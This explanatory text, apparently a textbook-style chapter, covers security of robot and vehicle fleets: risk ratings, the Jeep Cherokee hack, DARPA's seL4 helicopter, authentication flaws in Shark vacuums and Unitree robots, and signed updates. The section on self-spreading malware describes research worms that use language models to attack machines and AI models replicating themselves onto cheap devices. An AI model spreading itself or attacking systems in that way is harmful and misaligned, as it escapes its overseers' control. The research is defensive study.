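Rating by reachability requires only a diagram of the connections, so analysts can do it before anyone has written the software, and they will rarely disagree. It also gives priority to remote attacks, which are the easiest to repeat across a fleet. But it doesn't account for how well a system is protected, so a server with a guessable password gets the same rating as a well-defended one.

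CVSS takes account of whether an attack needs a login and how complex it is, and many published flaws already have a score. However, Breier and Hou point out that a physical attack can never score above 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Like reachability, CVSS therefore underrates attacks by people who can touch the device, which matters for robots that spend the day unattended on a pavement.

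Of these approaches, only rating by effort distinguishes an open service port from a hardened chip, but analysts have to guess most of the inputs. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who found that it gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. The points for time also rise abruptly, from 4 for an attack that takes four weeks to 17 for one that takes five. Changing the estimate for the false command from five weeks to four would lower its total from 26 points to 13 and raise its feasibility from very low to high.

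Effort is still the best basis for the final decision, as long as the team tries several plausible inputs and checks whether the answer changes. Reachability is good enough for an early sort, and CVSS is good enough for known flaws in purchased software.

### When one robot opens the rest

The two threats may also be connected. If every robot uses the same secret key to check that commands are genuine, a thief who extracts the key from one stolen robot may be able to forge commands to the other 1,999. Breier and Hou's reference values give extracting the key a total of only 3 or 4 points if the manufacturer has left a service port open. The false command then becomes easy to send, and its risk value by effort rises from 2 to 5.

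The same path scores very low on both reachability and CVSS because it starts with physical access. It would score just as low if each robot had its own key in a well-tested security chip, even though the thief would then gain control of at most one robot.

To correct this, Breier and Hou add a property they call leverage. Leverage is local if the result of an attack stays with the device that the attacker handled. It is extended if the result works on other devices or defeats a check that other protections depend on, such as the check on new software. When leverage is extended and the impact is major or severe, a manufacturer may not assume that its hardware would resist the attack. Analysts rate the attack as if the hardware had no special resistance until someone has tested this.

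Breier and Hou applied this to ten published attacks on car components from 2008 to 2025. All ten needed physical access, so each would have scored very low on reachability and CVSS. Eight had extended leverage. This is good evidence that physical attacks can matter well beyond one vehicle. But Breier and Hou chose the cases themselves, and all ten attacks had succeeded, so the sample can't show how often the rule would require expensive tests of hardware that was already secure.

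### The fleet-wide calculation

Simultaneous failure is a separate problem that would remain even if every robot had its own key. An analyst considering one robot at a time would probably rate the harm from a false command as major, which gives a risk value of 1 when the attack is rated by effort. Considering the whole fleet raises the impact to severe and the risk value to 2, still lower than the value for the theft. The scale has no level above severe, so one robot killing a pedestrian gets the same impact rating as 2,000 robots failing in traffic.

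Averages also obscure the difference. Suppose that each of the company's 2,000 robots has a 1 per cent chance per year of being stolen, and that there is a 1 per cent chance per year of a false command to the whole fleet. Each threat affects an average of 20 robots a year. If thefts are independent, the company will usually lose between about 11 and 29 robots a year, and can budget for that. False commands will, on average, affect no robots in 99 years out of 100 and all 2,000 in the same minute in the other year.

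Attacking all 2,000 robots at once also does more than 2,000 times the harm of attacking one, because the robots have to share the 40 operators. If each stop takes 30 seconds, as before, 2,000 separate incidents add up to about 17 hours of uncontrolled driving. In a simultaneous attack, the operators can stop only 40 robots every 30 seconds, so the average robot is out of control for 12 minutes and 45 seconds. The total is 425 hours, more than 25 times as much.

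The company should therefore work out how many robots a single action can reach, rate the damage for that many robots, and record the number next to the risk value. The company can also use these numbers to compare remedies. Suppose it divides the fleet into 20 groups of 100, each with its own server and keys. An attack on one group would cause 1.5 hours of uncontrolled driving. Even if attackers broke in 20 times as often, the total would be 30 hours instead of 425. The benefit shrinks if all 20 servers run the same software, because one flaw may then let attackers into all of them.

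### Ratings that go out of date

There are too few known attacks on vehicles to check any of these numbers, or to derive a yearly rate for one model of robot. Expert estimates can only roughly fill the gap. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary.

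A feasibility rating can also be right when the analysts make it and wrong a year later. Breier and Hou give the example of an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a chip while it checks its software. The first attacker may need months to find the right position and timing, which gives the attack 27 points and a very low rating. Once somebody publishes the method, the same attack on the same chip gets only 11 points for a follower with unlimited access, and the rating becomes high. Since vehicles often stay in use for more than a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks from the start by how feasible they would be for a follower.

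AI is reducing the time and skill needed for many attacks at once. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. However, the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and that good security practice could stop nearly all of them.

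These real incidents affected organisations' computer systems, not robots or cars. For the delivery company, the warning applies most directly to the fleet server, which is an ordinary computer system except that it can send commands to the fleet. If AI tools cut the time needed to break into it from six months to one, the false command falls from 26 points to 13. Its risk value rises from 2 to 5, although the fleet hasn't changed.

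Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) supports lower ratings for expertise as well as time. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused the company's models, and concludes that attackers can work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. The cases come from one company's monitoring, so they can't show how common such attacks are overall.

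Threat assessments can change within weeks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that vendors were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 1 December the agency told organisations to reassess their risk, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

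### Malware that spreads by itself

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. A worm that could spread between robots might let an attacker reach the whole fleet without attacking the fleet server. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The worm runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra.

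The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines over fifteen seven-day runs. It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. But the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and had not tried to hide the worm. Patching and dividing the network would still block its spread.

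*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether such malware could run on cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps needed to replicate but made mistakes when combining them, while larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models might be able to complete the sequence within months.

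An AI worm does not appear to have spread between cars or drones in any public demonstration, let alone a real outbreak. Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* presents a security expert's view of how one might threaten them, which is a reason to examine this kind of attack but not evidence that it works. Vehicles differ from television boxes in their software and protections, and infecting a robot's computer doesn't necessarily give a worm control of the wheels.

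A worm would also spread more slowly than a false command. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected robots to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, a worm would need about 33 days to spread from one robot to all 2,000. The company would have time to notice the worm and isolate the infected robots, whereas a false command from the server could reach every robot within seconds.

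### Choosing the treatment

The company should deal with the false command first. It can avoid part of the risk by removing any function that lets the server move every robot at once, and reduce the rest by dividing the fleet and giving each robot its own key. It can share the financial loss with an insurer, but that doesn't make a person in the road any safer.

Once a stolen robot contains nothing a thief could use against the others, theft is mainly a financial loss. The company can insure against it, or accept the risk if better locks and trackers would cost more than the robots they save.

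When the company accepts a risk, it should write down the assumptions behind the decision, such as "an attacker would need six months". Breier and Hou would reopen the decision if the design changes, another shared key is found, or someone publishes an attack on a similar component. The company should also reopen it if the cost of attacks falls markedly, since that can make the written assumption false even if the robot hasn't changed.

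## Separating the controls that move a device from its other software

Dividing the software inside each robot limits what an attacker can do after getting into part of it, just as dividing a fleet into groups limits how many robots one attack can reach. A flaw in the program that connects to customers' phones might let a stranger open the lid, but it shouldn't let anyone turn the wheels. In many machines it could, because that program shares a network or a computer with the one that controls the wheels.

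### How a radio can reach the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units. Most of them exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, on which every unit receives every message. A standard CAN message has a label identifying its content but no proof of which unit sent it. A brake controller will therefore usually act on a correctly formed command, even one sent by the radio.

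Manufacturers have good reasons to connect a car's radio to its other systems. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, gives the examples of a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up and a single connection through which a garage can update every unit. A hacked CD player would be a minor problem by itself, but these links also let the attacker reach the rest of the car through it.

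The 2011 study was the second by a group at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington. In 2010 the group had shown that an attacker connected to a car's internal network could stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. For the second study, the researchers looked for ways in that didn't require touching the car. They gained control through mechanics' equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the mobile-phone link. They did not name the model.

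### The Jeep demonstration

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, the researchers behind the 2015 Jeep demonstration, first attacked a Ford and a Toyota from inside the cars. Toyota responded that its priority was to prevent remote attacks. The pair then compared the designs of many cars, looking for a large attack surface, few barriers protecting the driving controls, and many functions under computer control. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three that stood out.

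The Jeep could brake by itself to keep its distance from the car ahead, and could steer to stay in its lane or to park. These features work only if the brakes and steering accept commands from other computers. Valasek and Miller (2015) acknowledge in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that such features probably make driving safer, but point out that they also give an attacker a way to control the brakes and steering.

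The car had one internal network for driving and another for comforts such as heating and seats, but the radio was on both. The attack had three stages:

1. The radio ran a service that outsiders could reach over the mobile network. A flaw in it let the researchers run their own software on the radio's main processor.
2. That processor could not send messages to the driving network directly. A second chip in the radio acted as a gateway, but it accepted new software without checking where the software came from, so the researchers replaced its program.
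3. The altered gateway sent commands to the driving network, and the controllers there obeyed them.

In July 2015 the pair interfered with a Jeep from miles away while a reporter from *Wired* drove it on a highway, as Fortune (2015) recounts. They disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, cites *Wired*'s report that the researchers could stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes only at lower speeds, and could steer only in reverse. Further research let them affect steering and braking at speed. Fiat Chrysler argued that its fixes already prevented this from being done remotely, but the pair disputed that.

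Valasek and Miller had told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014 and about the gateway in March 2015. In May they added that attackers could reach the service over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. The company released a fix on 16 July, five days before the *Wired* article, and then recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. Its filing with the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (NHTSA, 2017), describes an attack that required expert knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that he and Valasek could attack any of the 1.4 million vehicles from a living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on. The accounts are compatible because the researchers needed a Jeep to study but did not need to touch the one they attacked.

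NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) shows that when the regulator began checking the recall, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, only the demonstration. This suggests that criminals had not used the flaw, but it isn't strong evidence because, according to Miller, the attack left almost no traces.

The mobile carrier blocked the long-range route within days of the fix. Fiat Chrysler estimated that an attacker then had to be within about 30 metres, and that only the owners who subscribed to a Wi-Fi hotspot, about 3 per cent, were still exposed. Repairing the cars took much longer because owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38 per cent of the vehicles had been dealt with by October 2015 and 98.6 per cent by July 2017.

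Valasek and Miller did not study the fix in depth, but found that an updated Jeep no longer accepted incoming internet connections, which their attack had relied on. The update could not change the car's wiring, so the radio stayed connected to both networks.

### Barriers inside the machine

The most basic measure is to put the driving controls on a network that nothing else can reach. Öz reports that Srijita Basu, who led the 2026 study of car flaws, recommends separating them from entertainment and externally connected components. This requires extra wiring and rules out any feature that needs data from both sides, such as the speed-sensitive radio. The separation typically fails when a single device connects to both networks, as the Jeep's radio did. Maintenance equipment can also connect them. Checkoway and colleagues warn that garages plug laptops, many of them online, into a car's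 most important networks, and the delivery company's technicians may do the same at the depot.

Complete separation is rarely practical, so engineers often put a gateway between the networks that passes only listed messages. In the delivery robot, a gateway between the communications computer and the driving computer might follow these rules:

| Incoming message | Gateway's response |
|---|---|
| New destination | Pass if it is in the robot's district |
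| Suggested path | Pass to the route planner, which still checks for obstacles |
| Stop | Pass |
| Operator's steering command | Pass at walking pace or slower |
| Direct setting for a motor or brake | Block |
| New software for the gateway | Block unless the manufacturer has signed it |

Engineers have to revise and test the list whenever they add a function, and an overly strict list can block a message that the robot needs. A more serious problem arises if an attacker can rewrite the gateway itself. In 2016, researchers from Keen Security Lab attacked a Tesla Model S that had the same weakness as the Jeep, and Tesla responded by making its gateway check that code was signed. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued if the Jeep's gateway had done this. They would probably have shown only that they could take over the radio.

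Suppose attackers have a 20 per cent chance of breaking into the robot's communications computer in a given year. A gateway that stops nine out of ten of those who break in reduces their chance of reaching the wheels to 2 per cent. But if the gateway accepts any new program they send it, the chance stays close to 20 per cent.

Hardware isolation protects programs from one another by running them on separate chips, or on one chip whose circuits stop each program from changing another's memory. Separate chips cost money, take up space and use battery power, and the car industry has been moving towards the combined chips that Basu and colleagues describe. Isolation on a single chip tends to fail at the parts that programs still share. For instance, a camera's circuitry may be able to write straight into memory, bypassing the processor's checks, unless engineers have set up additional hardware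 to restrict it.

Memory-safe languages prevent many of the mistakes that let attackers in. Most programs for small devices are written in C or C++, which do not stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to run other code. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. The main drawback is having to rewrite software that already works. Programs written in these languages typically fail because of other kinds of mistakes, such as opening the wrong customer's lid. New code may also depend on old drivers written in C.

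Removing functions that nobody needs is usually the cheapest measure, and it was part of Fiat Chrysler's fix. It can make a device less convenient, for example if technicians can no longer connect to a robot remotely. It often fails because somebody does need the function. The US military normally restricts USB ports, but Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a military helicopter that kept one for storing flight data, which gave testers a way to insert a virus.

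Miller thinks that cars can be secured by carefully using methods that already protect office networks, without fundamentally new ideas. He includes attack detection among these methods because he and Valasek attacked their Jeep hundreds of times and it never reported a problem to the manufacturer. He also complained that nobody outside the industry could find out which cars had gateways or checked their code, so buyers could not compare them.

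### A helicopter that testers could not take over

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the strongest test of separation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme hired professional attackers, known as a red team, to look for weaknesses by trying to take over a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

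Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team at first found several simple ways into the quadcopter, whose radio link had no encryption. The team also broke into the helicopter's software within an hour, through badly configured and faulty components from other companies, and could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

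The new design relied on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and which programs can communicate, so a mistake in it can undermine every barrier above it. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to have produced a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code does what its specification describes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the project, sets out what further proofs guarantee for a suitably configured system:

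- No program can gain more access than the system's policy gives it.
- No program can change data that the policy does not let it change.
- No program can learn another's data without permission.

seL4 enforces this separation by requiring a program to hold a capability for anything it uses. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a message channel, and specifies what the holder may do with it. A camera program without a capability for the channel to the flight controls cannot send anything through it.

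The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected and that engineers have configured the system correctly. They don't cover timing channels, in which a program works out secrets from how long operations take. They also don't show that the programs running on the kernel are correct, or that the policy is sensible. For example, if the policy lets the camera program send commands to the rotors, seL4 will deliver them.

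Each aircraft had a flight computer, which flew it, and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communications. On the quadcopter, the team confined the camera and Wi-Fi software to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct access to the rest of the system. Only one small component could pass commands to the flight computer, and it first checked that they came from the ground station. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code.

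The helicopter's mission computer had 87,000 lines of existing code, so the engineers changed it in stages. They first moved all of it into one virtual machine on seL4, which didn't make it safer but prepared them to divide it. They then split it into several parts with limited communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, including the ground link, in a memory-safe language called Ivory, and left the camera software in its own virtual machine. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had not been proved correct, because outsiders could reach it only through the mission computer. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, which is good evidence that a company can use the method without a staff of mathematicians.

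The red team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter, but failed to get in. The project then gave the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful break-in there. The team could interfere with the camera and send false camera data, but could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter withstood attacks in flight with pilots on board, including one by malicious camera software and another through the USB port.

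The tests excluded radio jamming, which no software can prevent. The red team concluded that the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack", which is more cautious than DARPA's statement that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay stuck. According to the project article, the link between the proofs and the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The engineers added the proved kernel, the new layout and the safer language over three phases. The red team tested the rebuilt parts after each phase and never found a flaw in them that it could exploit, so the results don't show how much each measure contributed. Dividing up the software might have stopped many of the attacks even on an ordinary kernel.

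DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) completed a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for drones. That software handles autonomous behaviour such as navigating around obstacles, while a separate autopilot flies the aircraft. This shows that the approach can work with software that is more autonomous than the helicopter's, but integrating the software does not test its security. UNSW, the Australian university where researchers worked on seL4, lists a secure communication device based on it that several countries' armed forces use. None of these is a mass-market product like a delivery robot, whose manufacturer would have to recover the cost of the redesign from sales of much cheaper machines.

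### When the parts have to talk

One objection is that an autonomous device can't keep these parts separate, because it needs data from them to move. Unlike a car's radio, a delivery robot's cameras are necessary for driving. The Little Bird had the same problem. Its camera, which had the least trusted software on board, could lock on to a place on the ground and work out the coordinates, and the helicopter would then circle that place.

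The engineers let data through but restricted its form. The camera software could send data only to the mission manager, a trusted program that checked the data before using it. Attackers often exploit mistakes in programs that read incoming data, such as this checking code, so DARPA's teams applied formal verification to those programs as well.

Separation protects against malformed data better than against false data. Suppose an attacker controls a delivery robot's camera software, which can send the driving computer only a list of obstacles. The attacker can leave a pram off the list, and the list will still pass every format check. Without separation, though, the attacker could also set the wheel speeds and switch off the lidar that might have detected the pram. Separation prevents both, so a safety monitor may still detect the omission.

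The objection is therefore right that separation can't guarantee some properties. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that the method becomes less useful when a property depends on large trusted components. Engineers can come close to proving that only authorised commands reach the motors, because that depends on a kernel and a few small programs. But whether the robot ever hits a pedestrian depends on cameras, maps and learned models, so no arrangement of networks can establish that it never will.

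Separation also cannot help when an impostor sends a permitted command. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any order, even to crash, and found no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. An attacker who logs in as one of the delivery company's 40 operators could steer a robot into the road, even if its controls are perfectly separated from its other software, by using commands that the gateway has to let through.

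## Checking who may send commands and updates

Even a well-separated robot has to accept some commands and updates from outside, so the delivery company has to check who sent each one and whether that sender is allowed to send it to that robot.

### One command from phone to lid

Suppose robot 1204 arrives with dinner and the customer taps "open" in the app. The phone sends a request to the fleet server, the server sends a command to the robot, and the robot's communications computer passes it to the lid lock. Each step needs both kinds of check:

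| Step | Authentication | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone to fleet server | Does the request come from this customer's account? Has the phone reached the real server? | Does this customer have an order in robot 1204, and has the robot arrived? |
| Fleet server to robot | Does the command come from the fleet server? Is this really robot 1204? | May the server open this lid, and is the robot standing still? |
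| Communications computer to lid lock | Does the command come from that computer? | Is it a command to open or close the lid, and nothing else? |
| Robot's report back to the server | Did robot 1204 send it? | Is robot 1204 reporting only on itself? |

If the robot left all authorisation to the server, anyone who broke into the server could open the lids of moving robots.

A robot usually proves its identity with a private key and a certificate. The key is a secret number that the robot uses to sign messages, and the certificate is a file stating which robot the key belongs to. The server can check a signature without having the key. Signed commands also need a serial number or an expiry time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again later.

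Manufacturers sometimes protect one route into a device and leave another open. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) describes this in Elecbrakes controllers, which apply a trailer's brakes. Elecbrakes had protected the controllers' software updates, but any phone within Bluetooth range could apply the brakes at any force without pairing, the step in which two devices agree on a secret key. Elecbrakes released a fix in July 2026, seven weeks after the report, but owners have to start the update themselves, and an older model with the same flaw still had no fix in November.

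### Shark's certificates

SharkNinja's Shark robot vacuums receive commands through Amazon's cloud service. Each vacuum has its own certificate and its own place in the cloud for settings and commands, which Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares to a private inbox. A certificate should have worked only for its own vacuum's inbox, but Shark's rules allowed it to be used to send commands to other vacuums' inboxes anywhere in the same Amazon region, the area that one group of data centres serves.

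A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that a certificate extracted from one robot vacuum gave control of another model, including a live view from its camera. Extracting the certificate required physical access, but using it against other vacuums did not. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 tested this only on vacuums bought for the research.

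The larger numbers in the news are estimates of how far the flaw might have reached. Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that tokay0 observed these vacuums but did not test or take over each one, and that there was no public evidence of attacks on customers. tokay0 also could not tell how many certificates had the excessive permissions, but an attacker needed only one.

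In Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, a tester from the security firm Finite State explains that the cloud service authenticated each vacuum correctly but authorised it to do far too much. SharkNinja received the report on 1 March, missed its own 10 July target for a fix, and corrected the cloud service on 20 July, about a week after tokay0 published the findings. Owners did not have to install anything.

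In February 2026, a flaw similar to Shark's exposed about 6,700 Romo vacuums made by DJI. Hengesbaugh reports that the programmer who discovered it had only wanted to drive his own vacuum with a video-game controller.

### Unitree's robot keys

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted the first setup message over Bluetooth from any nearby device, without pairing. The later steps, which connect the robot to Wi-Fi, required a key specific to that robot. But Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could exploit a programming mistake in the Wi-Fi setup to take full control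 of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), classifies it as missing authentication. That describes the Bluetooth step well, but the cloud service had authenticated the account and failed to check whether it was authorised to make the request.

Laflamme thinks the attack can spread from robot to robot but tested this on only two robots in one room, so the claim that it could spread through a large fleet is an inference. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

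Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check blocks the route as Laflamme demonstrated it, but an attacker who already has a robot's key can still use it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new G1 software followed on 1 September. The software reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. The same source also covers a Ghost Robotics robot dog that strangers on its Wi-Fi could steer without a login.

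In September 2025, two other researchers disclosed an earlier flaw in Unitree's Bluetooth setup that affected four models. Inside Telecom reports that all the robots shared one built-in key, so anyone who learned it could use it on every robot. Even with separate keys, an ordinary account could still obtain the key to someone else's robot because there was no ownership check.

### How many robots one credential reaches

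A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a key, a certificate or a password. As with the shared key discussed earlier, the damage from a stolen credential depends on how many robots it can command.

The company operates in only one city, so a credential limited to that city would still reach all 2,000 robots. If the company instead had 400 robots in each of five cities, the thief could reach only 400 of them with such a credential. Shark's certificates were also limited by region, but a single region contained more than 1.5 million serial numbers.

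Repeated thefts make wide credentials worse. Suppose, as before, that each robot has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If *g* robots share a credential, the chance that at least one of them is stolen is 1 − 0.99^*g*. The expected number of robots whose credential a thief holds after a year is therefore:

exposed robots = 2,000 × (1 − 0.99^*g*)

| One credential covers | Reached by one theft | Exposed after a year |
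|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 20 |
| A group of 100 | 100 | 1,268 |
| One of five cities | 400 | 1,964 |
| The whole fleet | 2,000 | 2,000 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every thief extracts the credential and that the company never cancels it. Narrow credentials are also much easier to cancel. The fleet server can reject robot 1204's certificate as soon as the robot goes missing, and the other robots keep working. To cancel a shared key, the company has to replace it in every robot, including those that are switched off.

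The actions a certificate permits matter as much as the number of robots it covers. A robot needs to read its own commands and report its own position, but it doesn't need to command other robots. If its certificate allows nothing more, a thief can send false reports from that one robot and do little else.

People's access should be limited for the same reason. Each operator supervises 50 robots, so a stolen login should give access to only those 50, not 2,000. But operators then can't immediately help with a robot outside their own group, so the company needs a quick and secure way to transfer robots between them.

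The fleet server is harder to limit because it has to command the fleet. Giving the robots narrow credentials doesn't stop an attacker who controls the server, so software updates need a check that doesn't rely on a single server.

### Secure boot and signed updates

An attacker who can replace a robot's software can remove every other check. Secure boot protects against this when the robot starts. A small, unalterable program built into the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the system is running. If a signature is wrong, the robot does not run that software.

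Secure boot can't stop an attacker from exploiting a mistake in genuine software after the device has started. It also depends on the earliest startup checks being sound. In 2019, *Vacuums in the Cloud* showed how to bypass secure boot on a range of robot vacuums that were otherwise well protected. The researchers also found weaknesses in how the vacuums generated their secret keys, and could gain control of them through the cloud. The manufacturers then strengthened their protections.

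Signed updates let a device check new software too. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, describes the usual arrangement, in which the carmaker keeps a root key that authorises other keys, and those keys sign the updates. Each update carries its version number, the unit it is meant for, and a counter that helps the vehicle reject older versions. An attacker who alters an update on its way to the vehicle can't produce a valid signature without a signing key. If they steal one, they may be able to install malicious software across the whole fleet.

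### Uptane's divided keys

Uptane is a standard for vehicle updates that is meant to withstand the theft of some keys. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), which proposes an addition to it, calls it the current industry standard. Uptane divides the work between two servers, called repositories:

- The Image repository holds the software that vehicles may install, along with signed information about it.
- The Director repository has an inventory of the vehicles and tells each one what to install.

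A unit that performs the full check installs software only if the signed information from both repositories agrees. The Director has to sign instructions on demand, so its keys are normally on a networked computer, where they are easier to steal. The Image repository changes only when there is new software, so the manufacturer can keep its most important keys offline.

Each repository also divides signing among four roles. Root lists the valid keys and cancels stolen ones. Targets signs the size and digital fingerprint of each piece of software. Snapshot signs a list of what the repository released together, so an attacker can't combine incompatible versions. Timestamp signs a short notice showing whether anything is new. A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, as *ASSURED* (2018) explains. If Root requires signatures from three of its five keys, a thief with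 two can't replace the others.

In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a genuine but old version of the software that contains a known flaw. Uptane numbers each software version so that a vehicle can reject any version numbered lower than the one it already has. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites researchers who found an early form of Uptane vulnerable to rollback during installation. The current Uptane standard treats rollback as a threat, and the deployment guide has extra advice for cases where the attacker controls the Director.

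An attacker can also keep a vehicle from learning about new updates by repeatedly sending it the same old information. Putting an expiry date on the information prevents this, but only if the vehicle's clock is right. Uptane's deployment guide advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers often spoof GPS signals. A delivery robot already has a satellite-navigation receiver, so its designers might be tempted to use it to set the clock.

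The three methods survive different compromises:

| The attacker has | Secure boot | Updates with one signing key | Uptane with full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the network link | Not relevant | Survives | Survives, but the attacker can block updates |
| Access to the robot's stored software | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| A genuine old version | Fails without a version counter | Fails without a version counter | Survives |
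| The keys on one update server | Fails if they include the boot key | Fails | Survives |
| All the signing keys | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The computers that build the software | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Uptane explicitly leaves out of its scope attacks in which someone inserts malicious code into an update before the manufacturer signs it. Such an update will pass every later check as genuine.

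Small units may also lack the computing power for the full check. Uptane allows them to check only the Director's signature, after the vehicle's main computer has checked everything. The deployment guide warns that an attacker with the Director's key and access to the internal network could install malicious software on such a unit. The unit also has no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key. In a delivery robot, the smallest units may well be the motor and brake controllers. The manufacturer should pay for controllers that can do the full check, because these parts move the robot.

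A contributor to *TUF*, a discussion on the forum for the update tool Mender, notes that rollback protection conflicts with being able to return to the old version after a bad update. The manufacturer can re-release the old program under a higher version number, but must first decide whether the new fault is worse than the flaw the update was meant to fix.

### The maker's own access

All these checks assume that the robots should obey the manufacturer. In the invented fleet, the manufacturer has no authority to drive the robots. But it writes the software that drives them, so it could give itself that authority in the next update.

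In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus directly for software updates and diagnostics. Yutong could also access the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet.

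Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) goes further, saying the test showed that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. The test is good evidence that Yutong had this access, but Ruter does not describe anyone using it to stop a bus, or any sign that Yutong intended to. EVMagz reports that about 850 Yutong buses were operating in Norway, so the potential disruption was considerable.

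The test also can't show that Chinese buses differ from European ones in general, because it involved only one bus of each make and the Dutch one was older. A new European bus with remote updates could give its manufacturer the same power. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, treats such access as a national-security risk. A buyer has good reason to consider which government could pressure the manufacturer, but would still need protection from a domestic manufacturer that made a mistake or lost its cryptographic keys.

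Outsiders may also be able to use a manufacturer's access. Ruter's experts found flaws in an update platform that Yutong used, and the provider has since fixed them. In August 2025, two researchers from Taiwan presented flaws in smart buses and the platforms that manage them remotely. According to ThaiCERT's *Smart Bus Vulnerabilities Expose Risk of Remote Tracking, Control, and Surveillance* (2025), attackers could have used these flaws to track buses, control some systems or watch the passengers.

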